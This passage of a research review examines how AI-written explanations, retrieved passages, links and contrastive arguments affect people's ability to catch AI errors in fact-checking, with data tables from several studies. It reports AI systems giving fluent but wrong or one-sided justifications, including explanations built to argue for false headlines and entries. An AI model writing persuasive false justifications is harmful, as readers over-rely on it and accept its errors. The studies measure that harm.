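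Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help people notice hallucinations, which are false statements produced by a language model. Each of 560 participants rated nine AI answers to general questions on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were correct, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. For example, the slightly wrong answer about swallowing gum included the claim that gum can often block the intestines, and the badly wrong one described gum tickling the organs and causing uncontrollable laughter. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all from before 2025, wrote the answers.

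One group saw only the answers, another also saw Google's top three results, and a third ran the search themselves with the query already typed in. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People without search results rated correct answers 0.32 points above slightly wrong ones. The gap was 0.62 for people given results and 0.74 for people who searched for themselves. Only those who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher than the group without results did. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer.

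The evidence in this experiment was mostly good. About 91% of the sets of results contained at least one correct answer, and only about 9% of the individual results contained a wrong one. Participants who ran their own search almost never changed the query. These conditions probably explain much of the contrast with the findings of Aslett and colleagues. The questions concerned familiar misconceptions that many websites correct, whereas a false news story may be a day old and appear only on the sites that spread it.

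The experiment therefore shows how people use good evidence against a false AI answer, not how they cope with bad evidence. Bink and colleagues came closer to testing how people cope with bad evidence by using a deliberately wrong summary, but an AI wrote that summary, so it was not a retrieved passage. Even the good evidence that Nahar and colleagues supplied had a limited effect, as participants who had it still rated answers with slight errors above the midpoint of the scale.

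## Explanations written by an AI: faster checking, and errors when the AI is wrong

People who get only passages have to find the relevant facts and combine them. An AI can do this and write a short paragraph that gives a verdict and the reasons for it. People then check claims much faster, but their accuracy depends heavily on whether the AI is right.

### How an AI produces an explanation

A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. To get an explanation, a person gives the model a prompt containing the claim and a question about it. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT, "Based on the evidence from Wikipedia, is the claim true?" and told it to explain in a short paragraph.

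For the Neptune claim, ChatGPT began with "Yes, the claim is true". It then named Voyager 2, gave the date of the flyby and put the number of known moons at 14. ChatGPT wrote these reasons after the verdict, as a continuation of it. Many newer models produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only what seems to be a summary of it. Readers cannot assume in either case that the explanation accurately records how the model reached its verdict.

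ChatGPT's verdicts were much more accurate when the prompt included retrieved text. Given only the claim and the question, it had to rely on what it had learned in training and was right on 59.5% of the claims, about the same as people who had no aid. Adding the ten Wikipedia passages raised its accuracy to 78.0%. Si and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so some correct verdicts may have come with bad reasons.

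ChatGPT wrote the explanations with the passages in its prompt. But participants who got only the explanations could not see those passages, and the instructions discouraged them from searching online. When ChatGPT attributed a statement to Wikipedia, these participants could not check whether Wikipedia supported it.

### Accuracy and speed with ChatGPT's explanations

The table compares this group with the groups that had passages or no aid. The middle columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right or wrong answer. The other two groups never saw the explanations, so their figures show how hard the same claims were without them.

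| Aid | Accuracy, all claims | Where the explanation was right | Where the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People with explanations were as accurate overall as people with passages and took less than half the time. At these speeds, checking 20 claims would take about 20 minutes with explanations and 51 with passages. Explanations were probably faster to use because they are shorter. The Neptune explanation has about 60 words, while ten passages have nearly 1,900.

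The totals were similar, but the results differed greatly on claims where the explanation was wrong. On these claims, people who read the explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so there is no sign that wrong explanations slowed them down. The 19-point gap between passages and explanations on these claims is about 2.2 standard errors, and the 14-point gap between explanations and no aid is about 1.7. The second gap is therefore weaker evidence, though it is in the direction that over-reliance would produce.

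Among the 16 people who saw explanations, those who spent more time per claim tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54), whereas time and accuracy were almost unrelated among those who saw passages. Perhaps the slower participants tried to reason out an answer without any evidence and abandoned correct verdicts. With so few people, the pattern could also be due to chance.

### How accurate the AI has to be

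Whether explanations or passages lead to better judgements depends on q, the share of claims on which the AI is right. Using the rates in the table, people with explanations are more accurate when

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

This simplifies to 0.08q > 0.19(1 − q), or q > 0.19/0.27, which is about 70%. The next table applies the same rates to AI systems of different quality and adds the score of someone who copies the AI's verdict.

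| AI right on | Passages | Explanation | Copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of claims | 69.0% | 66.2% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 70% |
| 78% | 73.5% | 75.6% | 78% |
| 90% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 90% |

The 78% row corresponds to the ChatGPT explanations in the experiment. Its figures are slightly higher than the accuracies Si and colleagues measured (73% and 74%), probably because participants saw different numbers of wrong explanations.

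Copying ChatGPT would have scored 78%, more than any group achieved. At the measured rates, people reading explanations for all 200 claims would correct about 15 of ChatGPT's 44 errors but reject about 20 of its 156 right answers. At those rates, reading explanations is more accurate than copying only if the AI is right on less than 73% of claims, and it is the most accurate of the three options only if the AI is right on between about 70% and 73%. Above that range, reading explanations takes longer than copying and is less accurate.

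The 70% threshold is imprecise because the 8-point advantage of explanations over passages when ChatGPT was right could be due to chance. The threshold would be 83% if the true advantage were 4 points and 61% if it were 12 points.

The calculation also assumes that people would catch the same share of errors with a better AI. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* They measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's reasons. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so raters cannot score well just by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. It also gives equal weight to answers that raters had judged correctly and incorrectly without the reasons.

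Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics and factual questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Zhu and colleagues also followed two smaller models through successive stages of training, including preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. Before this stage, one model's reasons led raters to reject 72% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had accepted without the reasons. After it, they rejected 60%. The researchers suggest that this training removed signs of error by making all of the model's writing more fluent.

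Most of this evidence comes from AI raters. In a small check, 19 students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers to mathematics problems and 80.9% when they also saw the reasons. Better models also tend to fail on harder questions, which may partly explain why raters miss more errors, rather than more convincing writing. Either way, the share of errors that people catch probably falls as the AI improves. If it fell from 35% to 20% for people with explanations and the other rates stayed the same, the AI would have to be right on 81% of claims before explanations beat passages.

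### How people caught ChatGPT's errors

When participants had only an explanation and correctly rejected it, the reason they gave most often was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant commented, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

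Most of the other successes came from personal knowledge or guesses, as one would expect when people have nothing to compare the explanation with. They can notice contradictions within it, but they have no sign that a statement is false if it is consistent with the rest. Such obvious self-contradictions are probably rarer with newer models, which would remove the participants' most useful cue.

Personal knowledge also led people to wrong answers. In 46.4% of the cases where participants rejected a correct explanation, they relied on what they thought they knew or on a guess. One participant, who had once toured Alcatraz, believed a false claim about a music room there where prisoners could earn playing time, apparently remembering something of the kind. In another 25.0% of cases, the verdict was right but the reasoning was wrong or poor.

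### Checking answers taken from a document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested explanations on a related task. Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to extract details from documents into a table, and a person then has to check the entries. In the study, 162 members of the general public, split equally into three groups, checked entries about three news articles on threatened animals. Each article had five entries: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

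GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights anyone can download, wrote the entries. Its original answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the entries participants saw. For an article on a Scottish project to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, one wrong entry placed the study in Alberta, Canada. The article's main finding was that putting out other food for predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. A subtler wrong entry instead reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

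One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the entry, and the third had an explanation written by GPT-OSS, which was given the full article. The last two rows of the table follow from the study's results but do not appear in the study.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per entry | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
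| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct entries accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Errors caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The derivation uses the fact that 70% of the entries were correct. If R is the share of correct entries that people accept and W the share of wrong entries that they reject, then

accuracy = 0.7R + 0.3W

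acceptance = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W)

Subtracting the second from the first gives accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2W − 1), so

W = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6

For people with explanations, W is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 41%.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in errors caught were too large for that. People with explanations accepted nearly every correct entry and also most of the wrong ones. At these rates, they would be more accurate than people with three passages only if more than about 74% of entries were correct, and more accurate than people with the full article only if more than about 82% were correct.

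People with passages caught the most errors, partly because they rejected more entries of every kind. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have tended to reject an entry when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. In this experiment, doing so led them to reject some correct entries but kept them from accepting many wrong ones.

The type of entry also mattered. Location and technology have short answers that a reader can match against the text. The other three entries were lists or summaries that drew on several parts of the article, which Irons and colleagues call synthesized answers. The aids made no clear difference to accuracy on the short answers. On the synthesized answers, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article and accepted far more entries than either of the other groups. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison,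 so it needs repeating, but it is plausible that people rely on the AI most when checking would take the most work.

The participants' ratings suggest that the explanations made people trust the entries more. On a seven-point scale, people with explanations rated their trust in the AI that had written the entries at 5.4 on average, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. They did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages. People in all three groups were about equally sure of their judgements.

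The prompt told GPT-OSS to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was correct. It sometimes argued against a wrong entry anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants had been led to expect that a different AI would check the entry and explain why it was correct or not, but they often got a one-sided defence of it. An AI that was free to reject entries would presumably have exposed more of the errors, so 41% is not an estimate of how people do with an ordinary AI fact-checker. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT was free to choose its verdict, and people still caught only 35% of its errors.

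### Why people believe wrong explanations

Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues often wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Names, dates and quotations make a text look carefully researched, but they are useful only to readers who can check them.

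In these experiments, people saw the verdict and the reasons together, so the verdict alone might have swayed them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change the rating. About half saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false". The others saw the label followed by reasons. About half of the feedback was wrong.

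GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because…". An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes the example of a false headline claiming that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation labelled the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign with a different name, with a stop in Raleigh. These details sound like news but do not support the headline.

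Danry and colleagues estimate that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding reasons for it raised belief by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the reasons lowered it by another 0.72. The label had the larger effect, but the reasons added substantially to it.

They also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this does not necessarily mean that falsehoods are more persuasive. People who already lean towards the right answer have much less room to move their ratings towards it than away from it.

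People who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were no less likely to be misled by the wrong feedback. Explanations whose reasons did not logically support the label were less persuasive, which fits with participants noticing self-contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations. But people cannot detect a wrong explanation by checking its logic if its reasons are false but would support the label if true.

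Even people looking for false explanations can miss them. A table in the 2024 version gives, as an example of an honest explanation, the statement that an aircraft's black box is painted matte black, but flight recorders are bright orange. Unless the table contains a misprint, researchers who had each checked the material independently missed a false explanation. The example came from a set of trivia questions, which the 2025 results do not include.

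### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI is asked whether a maze has a route to the exit. If it answers "yes" and draws the route, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a route. By contrast, an AI that judges a film review to be positive might highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review may still end by calling the film terrible, so the person has to read all of it.

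Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies, including the Quizbowl experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of the comparisons. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear gain of this kind from the explanations. However, Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

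Their argument helps explain why retrieved passages and AI explanations differ. A reader who learns from a trusted encyclopedia that Einstein was born in Ulm has settled the question, but a reader who gets the same sentence from an AI still has to check whether it is right.

A bad explanation does not prove that the verdict is wrong, either. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, another route may still exist. Someone who notices the flaw has to solve the problem from scratch, so the AI has saved them no time.

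In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people check more when checking is easier or more rewarding. The 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, the route it gave passed through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

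Drawing the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which are very tedious to solve by hand. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right…"), people accepted as many wrong answers as when they saw no route. They seem to have skipped the written directions because following them through the maze is hard work.

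Making the error obvious had the largest effect. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In a separate test with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. By this reasoning, the participants who followed ChatGPT chose reasonably, since they could not look anything up and ChatGPT was right far more often than people without an aid. Fok and Weld call it appropriate to rely on whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the AI. By that standard, following ChatGPT was the better policy, even though it meant accepting its errors.

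But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a mistake anyone could see, such as a line crossing a wall. A wrong paragraph about a planet or a judge may have no visible mistake, and making it shorter or clearer would not make the error visible.

### Results with newer models

Two experiments from 2026 fit the idea that explanations work best when people can test them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers and explanations from GPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer followed it on 62.5% of the questions it got right, and found the correct answer on 27.5% of those it got wrong. When people also saw explanations, these rates rose to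 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the question. Even so, people with explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The groups were small, with only 20 people in each.

Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles in which people had to choose a missing panel. Explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did not clearly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. In a related test, 27 people solved such puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy was 37.0% on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve at that step.

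Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants could not solve. People who had finished high school judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, and half of them were wrong. The 25 people who saw only the answers accepted 60.9% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. The 25 who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75.0% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the study's other results.

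Palod and colleagues describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative. Their figures are slightly more favorable, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. With groups this small, both the modest gain in accuracy and the rise in acceptance of wrong answers are uncertain. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, about 47% of the time.

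Giving people the evidence as well as the explanation might also limit the harm. According to a summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance in Warren's experiment with 208 participants, who often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

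## Showing explanations and evidence together

People check claims faster with an AI's explanation than with retrieved passages, but they miss most of the AI's errors. Passages help them catch more. Showing both might combine these advantages. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing so to limit over-reliance, although each participant in its experiment had only one aid. Showing both can work only if people compare the explanation with the evidence.

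### Passages and an explanation side by side

One of the five groups in the experiment by Si and colleagues had both the ten Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation. For this group, ChatGPT also cited the passage that supported each statement. The last column of the table combines the two accuracy figures for an AI that is right on 78% of claims, as ChatGPT was.

| Aid | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Minutes per claim | Overall accuracy |
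|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 | 73.5% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 | 75.6% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 | 77.3% |

Si and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between people who had both aids and people who had either one alone, and concluded that the combination might be redundant. They write in their introduction that combining the aids significantly reduces over-reliance, but their test does not support this. A rise at least as large as the one they observed, from 35% to 43%, would occur by chance alone about 15% of the time.

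But 16 people per group are too few to show that the combination makes no difference. Accuracy rose from 35% to 43% when passages were added to an explanation, but individual accuracies varied so much that this rise has a standard error of about 7 points. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 22. When an explanation was added to passages, accuracy where the explanation was wrong fell from 54% to 43%, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 5.

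Taken at face value, the figures favour showing both over showing passages alone whenever

0.08q > 0.11(1 − q)

that is, when the AI is right on more than about 58% of claims. People with both aids would also always do at least as well as people with only the explanation, but they would need more than twice the time. And at 77.3% they would still fall slightly short of someone who simply copied ChatGPT's verdicts.

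The passages did change how people caught errors. When participants with both aids correctly rejected an explanation, 63.5% of the reasons they gave referred to the passages and 15.9% to a contradiction within the explanation. Participants who had only the explanation cited contradictions most often.

Gaps in the evidence account for only a minority of the errors that people missed. ChatGPT was wrong on 44 of the 200 claims, and for 32 of those the passages contained all the evidence needed to judge the claim. Si and colleagues take the longer checking time as a sign that people read both aids. But 2.7 minutes is about a third of the time needed to read ten passages of this length, so most people probably read the explanation and skimmed the passages for support.

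### Links to sources

Many AI products give readers links instead of passages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such links with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

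Each participant saw right and wrong answers from Theta, with and without an explanation and with and without three links, in every combination. Theta was therefore wrong half the time, which participants did not know. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the explanations, and the AI search engine Perplexity found the links. The links all worked, were relevant and mostly led to accurate information. Participants were told they could open the links but not do their own searches.

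| Shown with Theta's answer | Accuracy where Theta was right | Accuracy where Theta was wrong | Minutes where Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

Accuracy was low where Theta was wrong, partly because the questions had surprising answers and the wrong answer often looked more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative. Adding links to an explanation raised the share of errors that people caught by about 6 points, a gain small enough to be chance, while adding an explanation to links lowered it by about 9 points.

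As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, people caught the fewest errors with an explanation alone, more with both an explanation and evidence, and the most with evidence alone. The explanation also becomes worth adding at a similar level of AI accuracy. Based on the figures for links, adding it makes people more accurate overall if the AI is right on more than about 57% of questions. A designer who cares only about average accuracy would therefore usually include the explanation, while one who cares most about catching errors might leave it out.

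Links had a limited effect partly because people seldom opened them. Participants opened at least one link for 28% of the answers that came without an explanation. When there was an explanation, they did so for 25% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. This drop could be due to chance, but it would also fit with explanations making people feel they have read enough.

When Theta gave a wrong answer, people who opened a link rejected it 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. People who opened a link also took about twice as long per question, averaged over right and wrong answers. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't show how much reading them helped.

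Some people caught errors without outside evidence, because 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the explanation began with "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

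### Documents on the same page

Warren made the evidence easier to reach. In the experiment, 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed the AI's verdict, its confidence and two boxes that opened to show web documents. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model from 2024. Its verdict was right for half of the claims, and its confidence was above 50% for some and below 50% for others.

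One group of participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less confident, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the confidence. One claim, for example, was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false with 31% confidence. The explanation of the verdict was that the claim distorted a quotation, which went on to say that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the confidence listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim.

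Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

| | Verdict explained | Confidence explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's advice when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's advice when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across all groups, people used correct advice 73% of the time and wrong advice 36% of the time. They also used advice more often when the AI's confidence was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). The type of explanation made no clear difference to how often people used advice. This result is better evidence than a comparison of groups of 16, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used wrong advice 4 points more often than people who saw no explanation, and a true increase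 of 10 points would also fit the data.

Explanations clearly reduced how much evidence people opened. Some participants apparently found an explanation and one document enough. People who trusted the AI more tended to report using the explanations more and the documents less, although these correlations were weak.

Every group had the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents helped. Measuring that would have required a group with explanations but no documents. Warren suggests that the explanations did not increase over-reliance because they quoted the evidence, which made flaws easier to notice. This is plausible, and one participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis of Warren's co-author Jingyi Sun, easy access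 to the documents may also have made up for weaknesses in the explanations.

The two options also make the results hard to compare with those of other experiments. Someone who chose "do more research" on a wrong verdict avoided the AI's error but had not necessarily worked out whether the claim was true. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a person with the same doubts had to guess, and half of such guesses would have matched the AI's wrong answer. People in that experiment who had only an explanation followed 65% of the wrong ones. The gap between that figure and Warren's 36% does not show that documents on the page nearly halve over-reliance.

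Warren's team originally asked people for a true-or-false judgement, but changed the question after three pilot sessions in which people often read the documents and ignored the AI's output. People with good evidence and enough time may have little use for the AI's verdict.

### Why people opened the documents but not the links

The headline figure is a share of answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment (22–28%) but a share of people in Warren's (64% opened both documents for every claim). The table compares shares of people in both experiments.

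| | Links, Kim and colleagues | Documents on the page, Warren |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one item | 119 of 308 (39%) | 205 of 208 (99%) |
| Opened evidence every time they had it | 45 of 308 (15%) | At least 64% |

The difference is large even on this basis, and convenience is the obvious explanation. Warren's documents opened beside the claim, while a link takes the reader to another website, where the relevant sentence may be far down a long page.

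However, nobody in these experiments judged the same claims both with links and with documents on the page. The tasks also differed in other ways: the AI's explanations in Warren's experiment referred to the documents by number, and deciding whether to publish a fact-check may feel more serious than answering a trivia question. High stakes probably don't explain everything, since Warren mentions an earlier experiment in which people opened links for health questions only about 7% of the time.

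People also seem to check sources more often when they are being observed. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. These people checked sources 64% of the time when they had them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. When they checked, they often avoided ChatGPT's errors, though in 4 of 30 cases they still ended up with its wrong answer.

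### Hiding where the evidence comes from

Warren removed website names so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Pilot participants had asked for the names, so the instructions told people to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some still wrote that they "found it difficult to fully trust" documents without a source.

Participants looked for signs of quality other than the sources' names, such as format, language and especially statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified the sources. No group saw the sources' names, so the experiment does not show whether seeing them would have improved people's decisions.

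By contrast, participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could see the web addresses, and one link for the Brazil question led to the CIA's World Factbook. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Visible addresses can therefore help readers judge the evidence, but they can also reassure people who never open the links.

### Citations for single sentences

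If people skim documents, an interface can take them straight to the sentence that supports each statement. Developers often assume that such short citations are easier to check. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) says this needs to be tested by measuring what share of statements people check correctly and how long they take. The paper measures how well AI models cite, and finds that requiring single-sentence citations can make the models cite less well. Citing larger blocks of text worked best for summaries of long government reports, and citing medium-sized blocks worked best for questions that combine two facts.

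A related experiment gives reason for caution. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models from 2024 solve arithmetic and reading problems step by step. Coloured highlights linked facts in each solution to their source phrases in the problem. Sixty-three students had two minutes to decide whether each solution was right. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same solutions without them.

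| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per solution | 47 | 62 |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 55% | 72% |

People worked faster with the highlights but missed far more errors. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 75% of problems. A highlight shows that a fact in the solution also appears in the problem, but the AI may still have used that fact wrongly or overlooked another one. Readers may have taken the matching colours to mean that someone had already checked the reasoning.

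When an AI answer cites only sources that support it, its citations don't show readers the evidence against it. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built an interface that shows evidence both for and against AI answers about scientific research. When a reader clicks on a sentence in an answer, the interface splits it into separate claims and lists excerpts from papers that support or contradict each one. The reader can then open the paper at the relevant passage, beside a short AI-written note on how it bears on the claim. If the excerpt cites another paper, the reader can often open an excerpt from that one too.

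Fifteen graduate and medical students used this interface for one claim and a chatbot that answers questions about the papers for another, for ten minutes each. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A doctoral student who did not know which tool they had used gave an average grade of 4.00 to claims rewritten after students used the new interface and 2.87 to those rewritten after they used the chatbot. Participants also correctly identified whether pieces of evidence had appeared in the sources 51.3% of the time with the new interface and 17.3% with the chatbot. That test favoured the new interface because the researchers had used that interface to choose the evidence.

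These results suggest that people can learn more from evidence when it is easy to reach and includes contradictions. One participant said that with the chatbot, they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. But the participants were experienced readers of research who had ten minutes for a single claim, several times longer than people spent per claim in the other experiments. The study measured how well they understood the evidence, not how often they caught a wrong answer. It also did not test what happens when the AI selects misleading excerpts or labels a contradiction as support.

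## Arguments for and against the claim

Someone who reads a single AI explanation can copy its verdict. If the AI argues both that the claim is true and that it is false, the reader has no verdict to copy and has to compare the arguments. This may protect people from the AI's errors, but it also means they don't get its verdict when it is right.

### Contrastive explanations

One of the five groups in the experiment by Si and colleagues saw contrastive explanations. ChatGPT received the ten Wikipedia passages and the claim twice, once to explain why the claim was true and once to explain why it was false. This group saw the two answers side by side, without the passages.

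The table adds the contrastive group to the earlier results. As before, it splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation was right, although the contrastive group never saw that explanation. The last column is again based on an assumed AI accuracy of 78%.

| Aid | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 58.4% |
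| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73.5% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | 69.3% |

Compared with a single explanation, a contrastive one raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT had been wrong and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT had been right. Neither difference is likely to be chance. Contrastive explanations therefore lead to better judgements overall only if

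0.21(1 − q) > 0.14q

that is, if the AI is right on fewer than 60% of claims. With an AI that is right on 90%, people would score 71.3% with contrastive explanations and 81.8% with single ones.

People stopped following ChatGPT's errors, but their accuracy on these claims rose only to 56%, slightly better than chance.

In their comments, participants most often said they had compared the strength of the two arguments (41.8%). One wrote, "The refutation seems more logically sound." In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments ended up supporting the same answer. For example, one false claim was about the "only" verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT's supporting argument called the claim true, but participants noticed that both arguments acknowledged more than one sled.

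The argument against the true claim about Neptune was weak in a different way, and its blunders helped readers. One was to treat proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had visited. Another was to claim that having 14 moons contradicted having "more than 13".

A false argument without an obvious error is much harder to reject. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre had led the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranked third of all time in wins, with 2,326. He ranked fifth. ChatGPT's refuting argument gave the correct rank, but some participants believed its supporting argument, which repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia.

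A careful reader who compared the two arguments would have seen exactly where they differed, and so what to look up. But people in this group had no passages to check, and they couldn't tell from the arguments alone whether "third" or "fifth" was right.

### Early debates without a benefit

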